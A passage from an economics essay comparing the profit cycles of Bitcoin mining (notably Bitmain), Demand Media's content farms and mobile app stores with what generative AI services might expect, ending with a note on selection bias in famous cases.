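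Mining companies' electricity connections may now be worth more than their mining. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) reports that in 2025 investors began to value these companies for their potential as AI data centres. The best-performing shares all belonged to companies with large AI data-centre deals.

Some early miners became very rich, but mostly because they kept their bitcoins while the price rose. Anyone who bought bitcoins at the time and kept them gained in the same way without mining.

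### Bitmain

Bitmain sells most of the machines that miners use. It had to publish its accounts when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in September 2018. The figures for 2016 and 2017 below come from AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese crypto player set for Hong Kong IPO*, and those for 2018 from the Taipei Times (2018).

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
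| 2016 | $278 million | $114 million | 41% |
| 2017 | $2.5 billion | $701 million | 28% |
| First half of 2018 | $2.8 billion | $743 million | about 26% |

Mining hardware brought in 94% of Bitmain's revenue in the first half of 2018, and the company had nearly 75% of the market. While miners competed away most of their reward, Bitmain kept more than a quarter of its sales as profit. Bitmain is better evidence than the California Gold Rush for the saying that shovel sellers profit most in a gold rush.

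Bitmain's profits depended on miners continuing to expand, though. It wrote off about $250 million in 2017 and a similar amount in 2018, mainly because falling cryptocurrency prices had pushed the expected selling price of some machines below their cost (Floyd, *Bitmain By the Numbers*, 2018). Its gross profit on hardware stayed flat in the first half of 2018 even though hardware sales rose by 31% (Ledger Insights, *Bitmain unveils IPO, reveals 90% revenue from hardware*). Bitmain let its Hong Kong IPO application lapse in March 2019 (The Star, *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse*, 2019).

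Bitmain still held on to its market. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed firms with almost half the Bitcoin network's computing power and found that Bitmain had made 82% of their hardware as of June 2024. Even with that share, it was cutting prices by the end of 2025, when miners were short of money.

### Content farms

Around 2010, critics used the name "content farms" for companies that published huge numbers of cheap articles to attract visitors from search engines. The best known was Demand Media, which owned eHow and Livestrong.com. It used software to identify what people were searching for and commissioned how-to articles on those subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011) reports that the company paid its 13,000 freelancers based on the advertising revenue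 it expected from each article.

Suppose the company expects an article on repotting orchids to get 1,000 visits a year, and advertisements bring in $10 per thousand visits, so the article earns $10 a year. If the writer gets $20, the company recovers that in two years and profits from then on. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) describes the quality of the articles as a minor consideration at best.

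Such an article is profitable only if it keeps its place in the search results, and Demand Media assumed in its accounts that it would. Most online publishers count the whole cost of an article when they publish it. Demand Media spread the cost over several years because its old articles still earned money, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Will an IPO Still Be In Demand* (2011). If the cost were spread over five years, the orchid article would show a $6 profit in its first year instead of a $10 loss. If its visitors disappeared after that year, the company would have lost $10 on it.

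Demand Media's revenue reached $253 million in 2010, but the company had never made an annual profit, and about 44% of its revenue came from an unrelated business that registered web addresses. Competitors were already copying its articles business. Its shares still rose 33% from their $17 offering price on the first day of trading in January 2011 (Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011)). According to Nieman Lab, the company was worth more on paper than The New York Times.

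Investors had been warned. Google had hinted the week before that it would act against content farms, according to Renaissance Capital. Demand Media's own prospectus said that search engines often change their methods and that the company could not fully control how many visitors they sent. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* estimated that 26% to 32% of the company's traffic came from Google.

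Google announced the change, later known as Panda, in late February. Demand Media's shares soon fell nearly 30%, although its revenue for the first quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier (AP's *Demand Media 1Q results ease worries about Google* (2011)). Most of the damage to its traffic came from a second round in April, according to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*. Demand Media later reported a 20% fall in visits from search engines (Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011)).

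Demand Media's revenue held up longer than its share price. *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* reports that 2011 was the company's best year up to then. But eHow's American audience fell by about a third, from 70.5 million people in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*.

Copycats would probably have eroded the profits anyway, since ten articles on repotting orchids share the same searches, but Google's change made the fall sudden. Freelancers had received their fees, and investors who sold early did well. Only Google could keep earning from the same searches, whichever site it sent people to.

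### Mobile apps

When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, a programmer working alone could sell to every iPhone owner without a publisher or a shop. That year, Steve Demeter said he had made $250,000 in two months from Trism, a $5 puzzle game.

The new phone platforms cut the cost of developing software and brought together the largest group of potential customers ever assembled, so the number of app makers grew rapidly. Bresnahan, Davis and Yin (2014) found in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications* that within about six years of the store's opening, the sheer number of new apps had made marketing, rather than development, the main difficulty. They also found a bias against entrepreneurs in bringing apps to market.

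The cost of winning users helps explain why revenue tends to concentrate among large sellers. Suppose a new player is worth $2 to an independent developer with one game, and $5 to a large publisher that sells extras inside its games and can steer players from one game to the next. Both advertise for players. Once a new player costs more than $2, the independent has to stop advertising. The large publishers then bid against one another, like the authors in the bookstore's auction, and most of their profit goes to whoever sells the advertisements.

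Apple took a 30% commission on sales by both small and large developers. The rate didn't depend on which apps succeeded, and competition among developers gave Apple no reason to lower it. A developer who left the store would have to give up iPhone customers.

### The three rushes compared

| | Bitcoin mining | Content farms | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became cheap | Computing power for guessing | Articles that match searches | Making and distributing software |
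| How fast sellers entered | As fast as machines arrived | Copycats were active by 2010 | An explosion of suppliers by 2014 |
| How long early profits lasted | The ceiling on a machine's revenue halved about every eleven months in 2014–17 | eHow's audience peaked within two months of the listing, then fell by a third in two and a half years | Marketing was the bottleneck by 2014 |
| Who held them afterwards | Bitmain and owners of cheap electricity | Google | App stores, advertising sellers and large publishers |

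Miners' profits shrank fairly predictably because nobody could change the rules of the contest at will, while Demand Media's prospects changed within weeks because it depended on how one company ranked its articles. Someone who sells AI-generated guides through one bookstore is closer to Demand Media's position, and their profit may last for years or end with the next change in the store's rules.

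### How generative AI differs

An eHow article or an app cost money to make once and then served any number of people for almost nothing. A service that runs on an AI model pays for tokens every time somebody uses it, so a large early seller has nearly the same cost per customer as a newcomer, apart from any bulk discount. This makes it harder to protect a lead through size alone, which suggests that early profits from AI services won't last as long as those of the biggest app publishers. The difference matters much less for finished works, since the tokens for a 30,000-word guide are a one-time cost of about a dollar.

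Paying by use also makes it easier to leave the market. A miner who has already bought a machine may run it for years at a thin margin, which keeps margins thin for other miners. A seller who rents a model by the token can stop as soon as sales no longer cover the bill. Unprofitable periods should therefore end sooner, but so should profitable ones, because sellers can return just as quickly.

Model providers charge by use, an advantage Bitmain didn't have. Bitmain was paid once per mining machine, so its sales dropped when miners stopped expanding. A model provider collects for as long as its customers keep using its models, even if they make no profit, although rivals can still force its prices down.

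AI's abilities also keep changing, whereas Bitcoin miners have been solving the same kind of puzzle since 2009. Better mining machines only made the old ones less valuable. A better AI model also makes older products less valuable, as Jasper found when ChatGPT came out, but it may make new kinds of work possible. Suppose each new ability gives the agency that writes product descriptions a three-month lead worth $12,000, and the agency spends $5,000 learning to use it. With two such leads a year, it clears $14,000. The profit from each lead is likely to end sooner than profits did in the earlier rushes, but a firm that keeps learning faster than its rivals could earn a series of these profits.

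Finally, generated work can bring in new buyers, as cheap anime portraits did in China. New demand lengthens the profitable period but doesn't make it permanent. If 5,000 newcomers a month entered the market for guides, which has room for 50,000 sellers, it would fill up in about ten months. If cheaper and better guides doubled what buyers spend, it would take about twenty months.

Bitcoin suggests that even very fast growth in demand may not help sellers for long. Prat and Walter estimate that the dollar value of a block's reward grew about fourfold a year between April 2011 and January 2013, which for miners was much like a boom in demand. Yet new machines mostly kept the revenue of each unit of computing power from rising above the falling ceiling. New sellers of AI-generated guides could enter even faster, because they need only a subscription, while new miners had to wait for hardware.

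### Famous cases are not a random sample

People remember these rushes because the early profits were large and then disappeared. Nobody would call it a gold rush if a few thousand sellers earned a steady living from a new tool for twenty years. The three cases therefore probably exaggerate both how much early sellers make and how quickly they lose it. Similarly, Demeter's $250,000 made news because it was unusual, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary developer earned in 2008.

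Three cases would be too few even if they had been picked at random. If early sellers kept their profits in half of all such rushes, three random picks would all show sellers losing them one time in eight. A better test would list every product whose production cost suddenly collapsed, before checking how its sellers did, and then follow all of them.
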